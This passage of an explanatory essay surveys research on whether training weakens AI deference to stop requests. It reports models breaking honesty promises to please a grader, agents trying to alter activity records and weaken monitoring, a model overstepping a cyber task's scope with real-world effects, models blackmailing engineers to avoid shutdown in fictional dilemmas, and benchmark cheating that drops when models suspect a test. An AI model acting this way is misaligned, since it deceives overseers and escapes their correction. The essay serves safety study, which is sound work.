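Work on reasoning models comes nearer to such a comparison. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems with extra instructions, such as how to format the answer. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, or from long worked examples, often followed these instructions less well, especially when their answers were long. Simple fixes partly restored obedience but made the reasoning worse. Breaking a formatting rule is much less serious than refusing to stop, and a model may simply lose track of the instruction during a long answer. Still, the results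 suggest that training hard for correct answers can weaken behavior that the reward doesn't cover.

### Early and late in one training run

The best evidence about longer training comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to try to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to observe directly because, when the grader rewards the behavior its developers intend, a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to do what the developers intend.

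The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, about what the grader rewards and what another authority prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the two copies behaved differently, the researchers could tell whose preferences the model was following.

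They applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
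|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty had come to depend on what it believed would earn reward. It broke fewer promises than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more when it believed the opposite.

An AI with this disposition might do very well on a deference test, because it would expect the deference drive to reward stopping. But the same disposition would lead it to EVADE once it realized that the reward code detects only refusals. Raising the deference weight would give it more reason to look for such gaps.

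A second set of tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the o3 versions sided more with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less, so the model had not just become easier to influence in general. When the researchers trained other models to please a particular authority, the method correctly identified that authority. In a separate experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

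The honesty result has some weaknesses. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in the models' thinking whichever way round the preferences were, and in the early version both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The result also comes from one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every training run produces the same trend.

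### How a habit spreads during training

Theory gives some idea of when to expect it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how traits spread through a population. Its central term is the covariance between a trait and reward. For a trait that is either present or absent, this equals

$$p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that show the trait, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without it. In training experiments on small language models, traits that correlated with reward spread and traits that correlated negatively declined. A trait that none of the possible outputs displayed could do neither.

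In the original interrupted experiment, CONTINUE earns 13 and STOP earns 5, a difference of 8. If the AI refuses to stop half the time, the covariance is 2. If it refuses 1% of the time, the covariance is only about 0.08, so refusals spread very slowly at first. A short training run could therefore make deference look stable when it had only just begun to decline.

According to the equation, deference can also erode when training includes no stop requests. If the AI happens to get more work done when it ignores incoming messages, it will come to ignore them more often and will bring that habit to its first conflict case.

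Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, explains in more detail which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

To see why, suppose an AI trains on 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets at most 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets at most ten. Working out what will earn reward and then doing it could earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it starts out very rare.

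This would be awkward for designers of a brain-like AI, because such an AI would meet a huge variety of tasks, and variety is also the usual way to stop a system from learning something too narrow. The prediction is about which strategies training favors, not how often real systems will adopt them, and the Olmo result suggests that other conditions matter too.

### Agents that tried to weaken their oversight

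OpenAI found that some of its language-model agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

These agents resemble EVADE more than CONTINUE, because counting refused stop requests would probably have missed what they did. Without a rate, it is hard to judge how common the behavior is or whether more task training made it more likely.

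Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of its task in nine of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The incident is only indirect evidence about deference, because the model was overstepping limits on its task rather than refusing a correction.

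### Training that improves behavior

Other results suggest that training can make models more willing to accept oversight, and that the improvement can last. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

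Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. The user asked for advice, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. This model also did best on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on cases like those in the test had improved the test score without a matching improvement in held-out audits. Tuning a deference drive on a fixed set of stop requests could similarly produce excellent test scores but little deference in other situations.

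The researchers also found that improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving during it. They concluded that Claude's misbehavior came mainly from gaps in its safety training, not from rewards that encouraged it.

The apparent conflict with the o3 results may arise because the o3 run deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic's training rewarded harmless behavior. Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen whatever its rewards favor. OpenAI has since used it to train traits including corrigibility, with realistic conversations that pressure the model or give it competing incentives. Neither company varied the size of the reward for finishing tasks, so their work doesn't show how well such traits would hold up if that reward became ten times as large.

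A more recent Claude model also seems to cheat less in some tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models on a benchmark of tasks that tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. It hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks, though it did cheat on a separate programming task with exploitable flaws. In the earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models acting as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances.

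### When the AI suspects a test

Good results like these are weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that earlier Claude models mentioned the possibility of a test in 1% to 3% of behavioral audits, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15%. It also reports that Apollo Research found so much suspicion of testing in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much more about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments.

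UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

The figure shows how much a test could miss, although considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it. Suppose an AI always defers when it suspects a test and refuses half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, it defers in 98% of all trials. In ordinary use, where it might suspect a test only 10% of the time, it would defer 55% of the time.

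Of 300 trials without a failure, only about 12 would involve an AI that suspected nothing. Those 12 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% in these situations, which matter most. Designers would need about 7,500 trials to get 300 in which the AI suspected nothing.

#### Measuring the effect on behavior

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic reports much more about how often a model suspects it is being tested than about how much that suspicion changes its behavior. In 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge using readouts of the model's internal activity concluded that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

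peralice tried a simple way to find out. In one of the tasks that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from a couple of days' work on one task. It matters for Mythos 5.2 because, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains, the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

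Suspicion may therefore explain some of Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on the wider benchmark. Its cheating on the programming task, which was not designed as a trap, also supports this explanation.

Designers could test deference the same way, by running each conflict case with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. But an AI might recognize the sign as part of the experiment. Højmark and colleagues found models that treated a choice between the grader and the user as a trap and picked the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. This is one reason the researchers changed beliefs through training rather than through the prompt. They suggest that their method could measure other dispositions that test awareness normally hides. For example, one copy of an AI could learn that its laboratory's stop requests are usually drills, and another that they are usually real. A difference in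 how often the two copies stopped would show how much deference depended on that belief.

#### Why bad results still count

A model that only suspects it is in a simulation has a weaker excuse for misbehaving. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

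If an AI suspects it is being tested, a refusal should therefore count against it more than a deferral counts in its favor. An AI that ignores stop requests it believes are fake is unsafe if it can't reliably tell which ones are real.

A model's written reasoning can partly show whether it suspects a test, but this check is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties this check depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI has also found that its agents write much less reasoning once they know that a monitor is present. A model that can do this much unwritten thinking could also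 decide, without writing it down, that a stop request is a drill.

### From language models to a brain-like AI

These results only partly apply to a brain-like AI. Language models first learn by imitating human writing, and Kutasov and colleagues think that much of Claude's misbehavior came from that stage. They suspect that Claude treated the fictional dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. Training on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail, which is consistent with stories being part of the cause. A brain-like AI that learned mainly from its own rewards might not have this problem, but training it on stories might not improve its behavior either.

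The findings about reinforcement learning are more relevant. During the o3 run, the model became more sensitive to the source of its rewards as training continued. Byrnes's warning against predicting a brain-like AGI from language models applies least to this part of their training. However, o3 had already learned about graders and developers from text before reinforcement learning began. A brain-like AI would have to discover for itself that it had a reward function, and it might form its first habits of deference long before then.

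A test result would also stay valid for less time with a brain-like AI than with a language model. Developers can stop training a language model, test it and release the version they tested. A brain-like AI would go on learning at work, so a perfect score in March might be a poor guide to its behavior in June. Designers would have to repeat the tests for as long as the AI was in use. They would need new cases each time, because every test would give the AI another example of what a test looks like.
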